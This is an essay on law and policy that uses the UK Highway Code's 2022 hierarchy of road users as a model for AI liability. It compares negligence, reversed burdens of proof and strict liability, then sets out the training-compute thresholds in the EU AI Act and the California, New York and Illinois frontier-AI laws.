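# Tiered duties of care by harm potential: the Highway Code's road-user hierarchy as a model for AI deployers

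## What the Highway Code's hierarchy of road users says

The Highway Code is the British government's rules and advice for road users in England, Scotland and Wales. Since 29 January 2022, it has given lorry drivers a greater responsibility to take care than cyclists, because a lorry can do more harm. The question here is whether the law can likewise require more care from people whose AI systems can do more harm. No AI statute appears to be modelled on the Highway Code, so the comparison is an analogy to test. That test depends on what the road rule contains, which is in places looser than the word "hierarchy" suggests.

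### Two orders under one heading

The 2022 revision of *The Highway Code* put three new rules, H1 to H3, at the front. In the current Code, Rule H1 sets out the principle that people "in charge of vehicles that can cause the greatest harm" in a collision "bear the greatest responsibility to take care" and to reduce the danger to others. The rule applies most strongly to drivers of lorries and coaches, and also names vans and minibuses, cars and taxis, and motorcycles. Cyclists, horse riders and drivers of horse-drawn vehicles have a similar responsibility towards pedestrians.

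The hierarchy itself, which comes just above H1, is a different list. It puts pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders and motorcyclists at the top as the people most at risk in a collision, with children, older adults and disabled people at greater risk still. One heading therefore covers both an order of people by vulnerability and an order of vehicles by the harm they can do. It is easy to miss that there are two, because the heavier party in a collision usually injures the lighter one, which makes each order nearly the reverse of the other. But they don't match exactly. Motorcyclists appear on both lists, and a frail pedestrian of eighty is at more risk than a fit one of thirty, though neither is much of a danger to anybody.

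Two days before the change took effect, Earl Attlee, a former lorry-driving instructor, told the House of Lords that he had learned of a hierarchy of road users in about 1976, with lorry drivers at the top and pedestrians and children at the bottom (Hansard, *Thursday 27th January 2022*, 2022). This reverses the official order, but it agrees with H1 if the hierarchy ranks responsibility. The charity Cycling UK had already preferred the name "hierarchy of responsibility" because, as Duncan Dollimore explained in *Why we need a hierarchy of responsibility in the Highway Code*, a "hierarchy of users" implies that one person matters more than another. The Department for Transport kept its own term.

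The middle rungs are vague. *The Highway Code*, a guide from the road crash victims' charity RoadPeace, lists seven rungs from pedestrians down to heavy goods vehicles, with horse riders one rung below cyclists. Yet the government regards riders and cyclists as equal, as Horse & Hound reported after some people read the list as a ranking. The 2020 draft had encouraged that reading. The *Summary of the consultation proposals on a review of The Highway Code* put pedestrians first, "followed by" cyclists and the rest, and put lorries and coaches first among vehicles, "followed by" vans, cars and motorcycles. The final text dropped the phrase from both lists. The vagueness is tolerable in H1 because nobody has to assign a vehicle to a class before setting off, but it would not be in a law that attached different testing or paperwork to each rung.

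H2 and H3 specify what drivers should do at junctions, which H1 does not. Under H2, anyone driving or riding into or out of a side road should give way to pedestrians who are crossing it or waiting to cross. They must give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and should give way to one waiting at the kerb. Cyclists should give way to pedestrians on shared tracks and to horse riders on bridleways. H3 applies only to drivers and motorcyclists. They should not cut across a cyclist, a horse rider or a horse-drawn vehicle going straight ahead, and should not turn if that would make the other person stop or swerve. They should wait for a safe gap in a stream of cyclists at junctions, on roundabouts and in slow traffic.

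Rules H2 and H3 reduce H1's long scale of responsibility to a few broad distinctions. Drivers and motorcyclists give way to cyclists and horse riders, and everyone gives way to pedestrians. A van driver and the driver of a forty-tonne lorry therefore owe a waiting pedestrian the same duty.

H1 adds that "none of this detracts from the responsibility of ALL road users" to look out for their own safety and other people's. The government's consultation summary had similarly said that the hierarchy as a whole was not meant to give pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders priority in every situation.

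### How the government made the rule

The revision grew out of a 2018 review of cycling and walking safety. The Department for Transport held a public consultation from 28 July to 27 October 2020 and received nearly 21,000 responses. The *Government response to the review of The Highway Code* (2021) reports that 78.96% of respondents agreed with H1 and 18.22% disagreed. For H2, 74.80% agreed and 21.11% disagreed, and for H3, 88.60% agreed and 9.00% disagreed. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are weak evidence of public opinion. The department also asked only those who disagreed for comments, so the written comments are more negative than the overall responses.

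Hauliers were the most worried about the legal consequences. The Road Haulage Association (2020), whose members run nearly 250,000 lorries, told the department that H1 "will translate into new legal liability". The consultation had not explained how far the greater responsibility would shift the presumption of fault after a collision, and the association thought it wrong to make drivers partly responsible for other people's behaviour "based solely on the size of vehicle". Other respondents feared that cyclists would take more risks if they believed that others were responsible for their safety. A third group wanted the legal presumption of liability that the hauliers feared, to give the hierarchy some force.

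The Department for Transport made only small changes to the draft's wording on responsibility before putting the revised version, *Alterations to The Highway Code* (2021), before Parliament on 1 December 2021. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Revision of the Highway Code Introduction and Rules* (2021) says the department reordered the text to emphasise everyone's responsibility. In the introduction, the sentence about everyone's need to behave responsibly moved ahead of the list of people at risk. In Rule H1, the caveat about everyone's responsibility moved up one paragraph, and the word "all" was capitalised. The sentence giving the greatest responsibility to those who can cause the greatest harm did not change.

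Officials also kept the most contested part of H2, the advice to give way to pedestrians waiting at a junction. Only 68.1% of respondents had agreed with it and 26.1% had disagreed, many of them asking how a driver could know what a pedestrian meant to do. The department answered that drivers already make this judgement at zebra crossings. The House of Lords Library's *Changes to the Highway Code* (2022) explains that either House could have blocked the revision within forty days. Neither did, and the change took effect while many drivers were still unaware of it.

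### "Must", "should" and section 38(7)

The Code uses "MUST" and "MUST NOT" for legal requirements and "should" for advice. The legal requirements rest on separate legislation, and breaking one is an offence. The duty to stop for a pedestrian on a zebra crossing is a legal requirement. The 2022 revision changed only advice, and Active Travel England told the public in *Highway Code changes set to take effect this weekend* that ignoring the changes would not bring a fine.

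Advice can still matter in court. Under section 38(7) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, failing to observe the Code does not by itself expose anyone to criminal proceedings, but any party to a civil or criminal case may rely on the failure "as tending to establish or negative any liability". "Any party" includes the defendant, so a driver sued by a cyclist can point to the cyclist's own breaches. "Tending" means that the court weighs the breach with the other evidence, and the breach may not be enough to decide liability.

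Members of the House of Lords disagreed about whether this changed the law. Hansard records that Baroness Vere of Norbiton, the roads minister, told peers "we have not changed the law, we have changed the code". A fellow Conservative, Baroness McIntosh of Pickering, read out the government's own press notice, including its warning about evidence in court, and drew the opposite conclusion. Vere then conceded much of the point, saying that if a lorry and a cyclist collided and the case came to court, a breach of the Code would be a factor. Both positions had some merit, because the revision created no offence and no new right to sue, but it did give lawyers a new official text to quote against a driver.

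It is less clear how much that text adds. RoadPeace accepted that the changes fall short of presumed liability, but expected them to help injured people win compensation. Mondaq's *Changes to the Highway Code 2022* (2022), an article for motor insurers, noted that courts had for decades weighed a vehicle's "causative potency", its propensity to cause damage. On that view, H1 put into writing what judges already did.

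The Road Haulage Association also argued for dropping H1 because the law already reflected the danger of large vehicles through rules on vehicle design, licensing, medical fitness and compulsory retraining. Its argument is more useful as a description of how British law enforces stricter requirements for more dangerous vehicles. A lorry driver needs a different licence from a car driver regardless of H1, which adds a general principle to those rules. An AI law that copied only the principle would copy the least enforceable part of the system.

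### Carrying the idea over to AI

A vehicle normally has one person in charge of it, whereas an AI system often has several. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes a financial loss involving a retailer that relied on an AI system, a supplier that provided the application, and a firm that built the underlying model. Which of them should bear the loss, and do their contracts settle it? The firm that built the model is a *developer*, a person or firm that builds an AI model or system. The retailer is a *deployer*, one that uses a system in its own activity or offers it to the public. The supplier may be both. H1 applies to "those in charge", but it is unclear who that is here, because the developer shaped what the system can do and the retailer decided where to use it.

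English law has a starting point for all three. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how that law treats unintended AI harm. It was published in July 2026 on behalf of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and industry experts. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects contracts to allocate the risk in most cases and negligence law to cover the rest. A pedestrian has no contract with the lorry driver, and a job applicant usually has none with the firm whose software ranks the applications, so negligence law matters most for people in the pedestrian's position.

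Negligence depends on both a duty of care and a standard of care, which the argument over H1 tended to blur. A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain others. For example, a clinic that uses AI to sort patients' messages owes one to those patients. The *standard of care* is how much care the duty requires in the circumstances. The clinic might need a nurse to read every message that the system marks as not urgent, while a shop sorting complaints with the same software might need only spot checks. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* summarises the taskforce's view that a person is liable if they owe a duty, fall below the standard and so cause foreseeable harm, and that a careless user of AI is likely to meet that test. The hauliers objected to H1 on the ground that every road user owes a duty of care, which is true. The natural reading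 of H1 is that everyone has the duty and the standard rises with the danger. A graded rule for AI deployers could take the same form.

The harder problem is choosing what to grade by. On the road, mass is a very good proxy for the potential to do harm, because a moving vehicle's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. At equal speeds, a forty-tonne lorry carries 400 times the energy of a bicycle and rider weighing 100 kilograms. The usual candidate for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model, but this is much more loosely linked to harm, because the same model can draft birthday greetings in one firm and advise on drug doses in another.

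Mass is also a visible and fairly stable measure of potential harm. A pedestrian can tell a lorry from a bicycle at a glance, but a person typing to a customer-service assistant cannot tell which model is answering or what it has permission to do. A van's weight varies with its load, but not enough to make it a lorry. By contrast, a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and a deployer can connect a previously harmless chatbot to a payment system.

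Harm on the road is mostly physical and local. It happens in one place, to the people who are there, and they generally know what caused it. Some AI systems, such as those that control vehicles, injure people in the same way. But a faulty screening tool can reject applicants in a hundred towns at once, and most of them will never learn why. A system's power to do harm also doesn't indicate who is exposed to it, because the same chatbot may be talking to a child and to a bank manager. On the road, the users who can do the most harm are usually the least vulnerable, so ranking users by harm or by vulnerability gives nearly the same hierarchy. With AI the two rankings differ, and a drafter has to decide which the law should follow, or how to use both.

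Nobody can pass off a lorry as a bicycle, but AI law has no such protection against mislabelling. This weakness matters most in a scheme built on *tiers*, classes of systems or firms that each carry their own obligations. Suppose a statute puts software that ranks job applicants in a tier that requires outside testing. A vendor might sell the same software as a "scheduling assistant" that also lists candidates in order of merit. This is *evasion by labelling*, which means describing or packaging a system so that it falls into a lighter tier without changing what it does.

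A vehicle's size does not show whether it can drive itself. Under *The Highway Code*, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if the Secretary of State for Transport has listed it as automated under an Act of 2018, regardless of how it looks or how its manufacturer describes it. While a listed vehicle is properly driving itself, the person in the driving seat is not responsible for how it drives. In a car with only cruise control and lane-keeping, the driver remains responsible throughout.

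## Choosing the legal form of a greater duty

A law that requires more care from people with more dangerous AI systems can take several forms, and European road law uses three. British courts ask whether the driver was careless, and expect more of drivers because cars are dangerous. Dutch law makes a motorist who injures a cyclist pay unless the motorist can prove an excuse. German law makes a vehicle's keeper pay even if nobody was careless. The choice of form matters most when nobody can establish what happened, because it determines who bears the loss.

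### Why harm potential should affect the duty

One reason is fairness. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American law professor George Fletcher argued that people have a right to compensation for injuries from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from any they impose in return. A pilot endangers the people under the flight path, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so after a collision neither owes the other anything unless one flew carelessly. Fletcher's argument rests on the idea that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from harm. Those who disturb that balance may continue a useful activity, but they have to pay for the injuries it causes.

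Fletcher applied this to cars at two levels. Drivers endanger one another equally, so a driver who sues another driver must prove negligence, but motoring as a whole exposes pedestrians to a risk they do not impose in return. He left open whether the risks of a car and a bicycle offset each other, because deciding which risks are of the same kind is "patently a matter of judgment". His theory therefore gives less guidance on the middle of the Highway Code's hierarchy than on its two ends, and the Code is also vague about the middle.

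A lender that scores loan applicants with AI is like a pilot flying over people on the ground, because the applicants can't expose the lender to a similar risk. Two trading firms whose algorithms bid against each other are more like two pilots sharing the same airspace, since each puts the other at risk.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for Fletcher's principle that one-sided risk matters in itself. He argues that it is overridden by how far each party could have avoided the risk and by who benefits from the activity. The loan applicant has a good claim on either view. Someone who asks a free chatbot whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat has a weaker claim on Slavny's view than on Fletcher's. The risk still runs one way, but the user benefits from the service and could have asked an expert.

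Fletcher's argument also differs from Rule H1, which is about how carefully people behave. He was explaining who should pay for harm afterwards, and his principle can make even a careful person pay. He did allow excuses, including unavoidable ignorance. Some courts, for instance, excused the owner of a vicious dog who had no reason to know that it was dangerous. A deployer could make the same plea about a hidden flaw in a model that somebody else trained.

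The economic reason for grading the duty is that precautions cost money, and are worth buying only if they prevent more harm than they cost. Judge Learned Hand put this into algebra in the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with a cargo of flour, after its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours without a good excuse. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of a breakaway (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

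B < P × L.

The barge's owner, the party claiming compensation, had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand added that the danger varied with place and time, and was greater in a storm or a crowded harbour.

Suppose a firm can spend £1,000 on a check that would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a £50,000 loss. The expected harm is £5, so the firm can reasonably do without the check. If the same failure would cost £50 million, the expected harm is £5,000 and skipping the check is careless. At that probability, the check breaks even when the loss is £10 million. Even if the check only halved the chance of the £50 million loss, it would still be worth buying, because it would save £2,500 on average.

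One standard of reasonable care thus produces graded duties without any tiers, and a legislature can state it in a sentence, as in Colorado's former duty of reasonable care for AI deployers. But the numbers are hard to fill in, because nobody has good figures for rare failures of new AI systems and it is hard to put a monetary value on wrongly losing the chance of a job. Fletcher complained that such formulas create an "aura of utilitarian precision" while leaving out unforeseeable harms. Those harms could be large for a new technology.

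The two arguments lead to different results when a reasonable risk causes harm. In the £50,000 case, the firm was right to skip the check, so the victim gets nothing under Hand's test. On Fletcher's view, the victim should still receive compensation if the risk ran only one way and the firm has no excuse. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, later described his own principle as Kantian and the rival approach as utilitarian.

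The hauliers' objection to H1, that the capacity to do harm is not fault, applies to both arguments. A lorry driver who takes reasonable care is not at fault, whatever the lorry weighs, but the lorry's size and weight help determine what reasonable care requires. A gap that is safe for a bicycle may be too narrow for a lorry. This doesn't justify making careful drivers pay damages, which needs an argument like Fletcher's.

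### Reasonable care, with danger taken into account

British courts consider a vehicle's danger when deciding whether the driver was careless, and again when dividing responsibility between a careless driver and a careless victim. In dividing responsibility, they reduce the victim's damages under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 to reflect each side's share. That share depends on how much each person's conduct contributed to the harm and how much each was to blame.

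In Lunt v Khelifa (2002), a pedestrian stepped into a partly lit London road about twenty yards in front of a car, and the driver still bore two thirds of the responsibility. The barristers at Pump Court Chambers quote the Court of Appeal's remark in that case that "a car is potentially a dangerous weapon". In Eagle v Chambers a year later, a driver affected by alcohol failed to see a young woman who was walking, in an emotional state, down the middle of a well-lit road at night. The trial judge cut her damages by 60%, but the Court of Appeal reduced the cut to 40%, partly because a car can do far more damage to a person than a person can do to a car.

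The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) shows how much such judgements can vary. A girl of thirteen got off a school minibus on a country road at dusk and ran out from behind it into the path of a car travelling at 50 mph. The driver had seen the bus but had not slowed down. On the same facts, the trial judge reduced her damages by 90%, the first appeal court by 70% and the Supreme Court by 50%, with two of its five judges dissenting.

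Lord Reed, who wrote the majority judgment, accepted that no division could be "demonstrably correct", because a driver's failure towards someone else and a child's failure to look after herself are different kinds of fault. He also explained that the car's danger points to serious blame for a driver "who fails to take reasonable care while driving at speed". The danger therefore increases the driver's blame only if the driver was careless.

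The driver of the heavier vehicle does not always bear the larger share of responsibility. *Contributory fault* (Herd, 2018) reviews later cases, including one in which a large truck towing a boat injured a racing cyclist on a narrow road. The court divided responsibility equally because both had been going too fast and the cyclist had his head down. This variation makes it hard for a firm to predict what a lapse will cost. A general duty of care therefore cannot replace a tier that requires a firm, in advance, to test a system or keep a person on hand.

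The same road user can be the more dangerous party in one collision and the more vulnerable in another. In Brushett v Hazeldean, a cyclist rode through a green light towards pedestrians who were still crossing, sounded an air horn and hit a woman who had been looking at her phone. The judge held them equally responsible. A cycling lawyer writing for the news site road.cc thought the cyclist's greater capacity to do harm must have counted against him. The lawyer approved, because the same principle usually helps cyclists when they sue drivers.

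In the Court of Session's *Nigel Dick against Joseph Merrick* (2024), two cyclists had collided on a shared path. Lord Sandison found that both had been riding at about twice a safe speed and had failed to keep a proper lookout. Neither was more vulnerable than the other, so he divided responsibility equally. He also wrote that the path was not a road and that there were "no priorities" between or within categories of user. No pedestrian was involved, and Clyde & Co's *King of the road (or path)* treats his remarks about categories as obiter, meaning they were not necessary to the decision and do not bind other courts.

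A graded duty for AI has to allow for the different harms people can do with the same model. A landlord may use a language model to screen tenants while a tenant uses it to write a complaint, but only the landlord can use it to refuse somebody a home.

The most important recent case for AI is *Maina Kumari Rai v Advantage Insurance Company Limited* (2026), which the pedestrian lost in the High Court of Justice. A driver turning right into a slip road hit Rai as she crossed it in the dark, and she suffered a serious brain injury. The judge cited *Lunt v Khelifa* and said that a driver turning across the path of pedestrians has a "heightened duty" to watch the road ahead. But Rai wore dark clothes against an unlit background, and part of the car's frame blocked the driver's view for some of the turn. Nobody could establish her walking speed, the point of impact or whether she was already well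 into the road. Because Rai had to prove carelessness, this uncertainty counted against her, and the judge dismissed the claim. The collision happened six weeks before H1 took effect, but H1 would not have moved the burden of proof, because the Code is only evidence.

Suppose a clinic uses AI to sort patients' messages, and the system marks one about chest pain as not urgent. The patient has a heart attack before anyone reads it. To win in negligence, she must show that a reasonable clinic would have had someone read the message sooner, and that this would have prevented at least some of the harm. The graded standard helps her because having a nurse read the message is a small burden compared with the possible loss. She may not need to know how the model works if her complaint is that the clinic relied on it too much. Her claim is harder to prove if the clinic replies that it tested the system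 properly and could not have foreseen this error, because the evidence on that point is in the clinic's and the developer's records, which she does not have.

Claims against deployers are easier when the error is visible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, because its website chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and did not have to explain why the chatbot had given it. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool has no such record and may not know that the employer used one.

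### Moving the burden of proof

Article 185 of the Dutch road traffic act covers collisions between a motor vehicle and someone not in one, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. The vehicle's owner or keeper must pay for the injury unless they prove force majeure, a cause for which the driver bears no blame at all. Dutch courts interpret this narrowly. A hidden defect in the vehicle does not qualify, and another person's mistake does so only if it was so unlikely that the driver did not have to allow for it.

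The courts have also guaranteed minimum compensation. A cyclist or pedestrian under fourteen recovers in full, and an older one recovers at least half, unless the victim acted intentionally or with recklessness close to intent. For older victims, the courts divide responsibility for the other half according to the facts.

These rules would have changed the British cases. The girl who ran out from behind the minibus would almost certainly have recovered full damages because she was thirteen. Rai was an adult who, the judge found, had looked the wrong way, but she would probably have recovered at least half. Even without the guaranteed half, moving the burden of proof might have changed the result. The High Court found that a careful driver "would not necessarily" have seen her before she stepped out. That finding defeated her claim because she had to prove carelessness, but an insurer that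 had to disprove carelessness would have needed a stronger one.

An AI law could shift the burden of proof through a *rebuttable presumption*, a conclusion that a court draws from given facts unless the other side disproves it. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022, withdrawn in 2025, contained a limited version. It would have let a court presume, in some circumstances, that a firm's fault had caused the AI system's output, but the victim would generally still have had to prove the fault, which is often the hardest part.

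A fuller version would require the patient to prove only that the clinic's system had sorted her message and that the delay had harmed her. The drafter must then decide what the clinic has to prove to avoid liability. If proof of reasonable care is enough, the law keeps the negligence standard and moves only the burden of proof. If the clinic must prove an outside cause, as in the Netherlands, it will seldom avoid liability, because the faulty output came from a system it chose to use.

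The version based on reasonable care has a practical advantage, because a deployer who will have to prove what happened has a reason to keep logs, test results and a record of who checked what. Under ordinary negligence, gaps in the evidence often help the defendant, as they did in Rai's case. A small clinic may be no more able than the patient to examine how the model works. Unlike the patient, though, it can refuse to buy a system that keeps no logs, and it can require the supplier's help in its contract.

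The Dutch guarantee of half compensation is harder to transfer. It protects people whose own carelessness contributed to the injury, which makes sense when the injury is physical and the victim already has strong reasons to avoid it. A person who copies a chatbot's tax advice without reading it risks only money, and guaranteeing half the loss might encourage such carelessness. A legislature could limit the guarantee to death and physical injury.

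### Paying without proof of carelessness

*Strict liability* is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Germany's road traffic act imposes it on the keeper of a motor vehicle, who is usually the person who runs the vehicle and pays for it. Under section 7, the keeper is liable if the vehicle's operation kills or injures someone or damages property, unless the cause was force majeure. The driver is also liable, but under a reversed burden of proof, and so avoids liability by proving that they were not at fault.

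German keeper liability is graded too. It has traditionally exempted most vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h. When German courts divide a loss, they consider each vehicle's operating danger (*Betriebsgefahr*), which is generally greater for a lorry than for a car. The act caps a keeper's strict liability at €5 million for the deaths and injuries in one accident, and doubles the cap if an automated driving function caused the harm. A victim who wants more must prove fault. Courts can reduce a careless adult's damages, in extreme cases to nothing. A careless pedestrian can therefore recover less under German strict liability than under the Dutch rule, which guarantees half the damages.

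The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on the market after that date, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

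Besides imposing strict liability, the directive helps victims who cannot see inside the system to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can have the court presume a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely. The manufacturer may then try to prove the opposite. If the clinic were in an EU country, the patient could present the message and the system's response as evidence, then use these rules to help establish the rest of the claim.

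But her claim would be against the software's manufacturer. The directive would not usually apply to the clinic unless it had substantially modified the system. A rejected job applicant would have no claim under the directive against the manufacturer or the deployer, because the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. For many uses of AI, the directive therefore leaves the deployer's duty to negligence law or other legislation.

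The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a narrower and stricter law for US states. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026), the institute compares the most powerful AI with blasting and storing explosives, and argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see". It also says that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms with little ability to test or fix the model.

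The Future of Life Institute's bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make developers strictly liable if a model causes catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. This liability would apply only if the developer used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) in a training run and the model is capable of catastrophic harm. Developers could not argue in their defence that the model had acted autonomously. Deployers would be exempt unless they belonged to the same group as the developer, though other laws would still apply to them. A contract that required a deployer to cover the developer's liability would be void.

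The bill therefore places the greatest responsibility on the developer and adds nothing to the deployer's duties. Victims must also prove more than its slogan suggests, because they still have to show that the model caused the harm. Deaths and injuries can be counted together over twelve months across all of one developer's models, so a family whose relative was the only victim of an incident might have to find 99 other deaths or injuries before the bill applied. That would be hard for people who cannot see what happened in their own case. Below that threshold, the family would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

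### The case against strict liability

Strict liability does less to increase care than its supporters sometimes imply. In the worked example, a strictly liable firm would not buy the £1,000 check against a £50,000 loss, because compensating the occasional victim costs it only £5 on average. It would buy the check against the £50 million loss, but so would a firm that faced an accurate negligence rule. Under strict liability, however, victims of the smaller loss receive compensation, and no court has to work out whether the check was worthwhile. Avoiding that calculation is an advantage in AI cases, since judges have little evidence for estimating the chance of a rare failure. The firm also pays for accidents that happen despite every sensible precaution, so it has a reason to use the system less.

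Using the system less can harm the public. Suppose that the clinic's software catches ten urgent messages that the old queue would have missed for every one that it wrongly delays. Strict liability would make the clinic pay for the mistake without rewarding it for the ten successes. The clinic might then return to a slower queue, whose delays would do more harm but would be harder to blame on a particular decision. For this kind of problem, Fletcher proposed subsidising the defendant or setting up a public compensation scheme, because the victim is still owed compensation even when paying it becomes expensive. That answers the complaint about fairness, but somebody has to fund the scheme.

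Strict liability deters a firm less when the harm it risks exceeds its assets. A firm worth £1 million can lose only £1 million, even if it causes a £50 million loss. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000, the firm's own expected cost is £100, so it has little financial reason to pay for the £1,000 check. Negligence law has the same weakness, but strict liability relies more heavily on the threat of payment. Germany addresses the problem on the road by requiring liability insurance for motor vehicles. The Future of Life Institute's bill contains no insurance requirement, although a developer's liability for a catastrophe could exceed even a very large company's assets.

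Insurance also matters for those who can do less harm. *Cycling priorities* (2013), a letter to the Law Society of Scotland's journal, objected to a proposal to make motorists strictly liable for injuring cyclists, and cyclists strictly liable for injuring pedestrians. The cyclist in Brushett v Hazeldean had no insurance, and the pedestrian's lawyers claimed £95,000 in costs, though road.cc thought she was very unlikely to recover that much. If a law made every deployer strictly liable, a small charity with a chatbot on its website could also face a large claim without insurance.

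Some of these objections are weaker when the defendant is a large developer. Few firms train the most powerful models, and those that do can test and change them, so making these firms pay for physical catastrophes fits Fletcher's argument fairly well. A typical deployer can choose a system, limit what it does and have someone check its output, but cannot repair the model. For deployers, the better starting point is a duty of reasonable care that rises with the possible harm. Once the victim has shown that the system was involved, the deployer would have to prove that it met this duty. A clinic could then defend itself by showing that it had been careful, but would usually lose if it had no records.

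## Grading AI systems by capability

A duty of care that rises with the possible harm requires somebody to estimate that harm in advance. On the road, a vehicle's mass gives a rough estimate. The closest equivalent in AI is *capability*, which is what a system can do, including any harm it could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Nobody can measure capability directly, so lawmakers pick a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for harm potential, and a *threshold*, the value at which a higher tier begins. Their usual proxy is the amount of computation used to train the model. AI laboratories rely more on tests of what the finished model can do.

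### Counting the computation in a training run

A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in a format that can hold both very large and very small values. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text that the developer has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The total for a training run is therefore roughly

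C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. That is more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but about a third of the 10²⁶ that California, New York and Illinois have chosen. Reaching 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters would take about 42 trillion tokens.

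Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should include only those. A model that has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token and learns from 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below both thresholds. The formula also leaves out some later training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts, so the computer must generate the attempts as well as learn from them. For this stage, a developer's own computing records are a better guide than the formula.

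### What the thresholds require of firms

The EU uses training compute as an initial test of a model's capability. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs in the "systemic risk" tier if it has high-impact capabilities (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, with amendments to July 2026). The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also move a model into the tier by decision. It must consider a list of criteria, including the model's size, training data, types of input and output, and number of users (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

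The three American states use compute as part of a definition, so a developer below the threshold has nothing to rebut and an official has no power to bring it under the law. AGORA's copy of the Californian Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The same two tests appear in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended New York law, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

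| Law | Upper tier | Main extra duties in that tier | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations (presumption), or a Commission decision | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report on risks from internal use | January 2026 |
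| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | California's duties, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Same as California | New York's duties, with a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | Disclosure 2027, framework and audit 2028 |

The duties in the lower American tier are light. A frontier developer whose revenue is too low for the upper tier must publish a short report when it releases a model, on matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. But in New York and Illinois the main civil penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply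 only to large frontier developers. Neither state lets an injured person sue for a violation.

In all three states, "catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed something like a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. These laws therefore don't cover a case where a very powerful model wrongly rejects a tenant.

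The states' laws differ most on audits. Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California had considered requiring them, but legislators answered opponents by dropping audits that would have begun in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53.

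Almost none of this falls on deployers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a firm is not a frontier developer in New York if it only uses, deploys, hosts or builds on other people's models. In the three Acts, "deploy" means a developer making its model available to others. New York and Illinois set penalties for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement, and neither Act defines that term. But only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so a shop with a chatbot should not face these penalties.

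The EU's systemic-risk duties likewise fall on developers, which the Act calls providers. A firm that retrains another firm's model heavily enough can also become a provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest setting the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than a clinic or a bank would use to adapt a model to its own documents.

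These laws most resemble Rule H1 in their opening statements of purpose. The Californian and New York legislatures both wrote that safety will partly depend on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Like H1, this principle calls for graded care but creates no offence. It applies only to developers, and the laws have no equivalent for firms that offer the models to the public.

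### Compute as a proxy for danger

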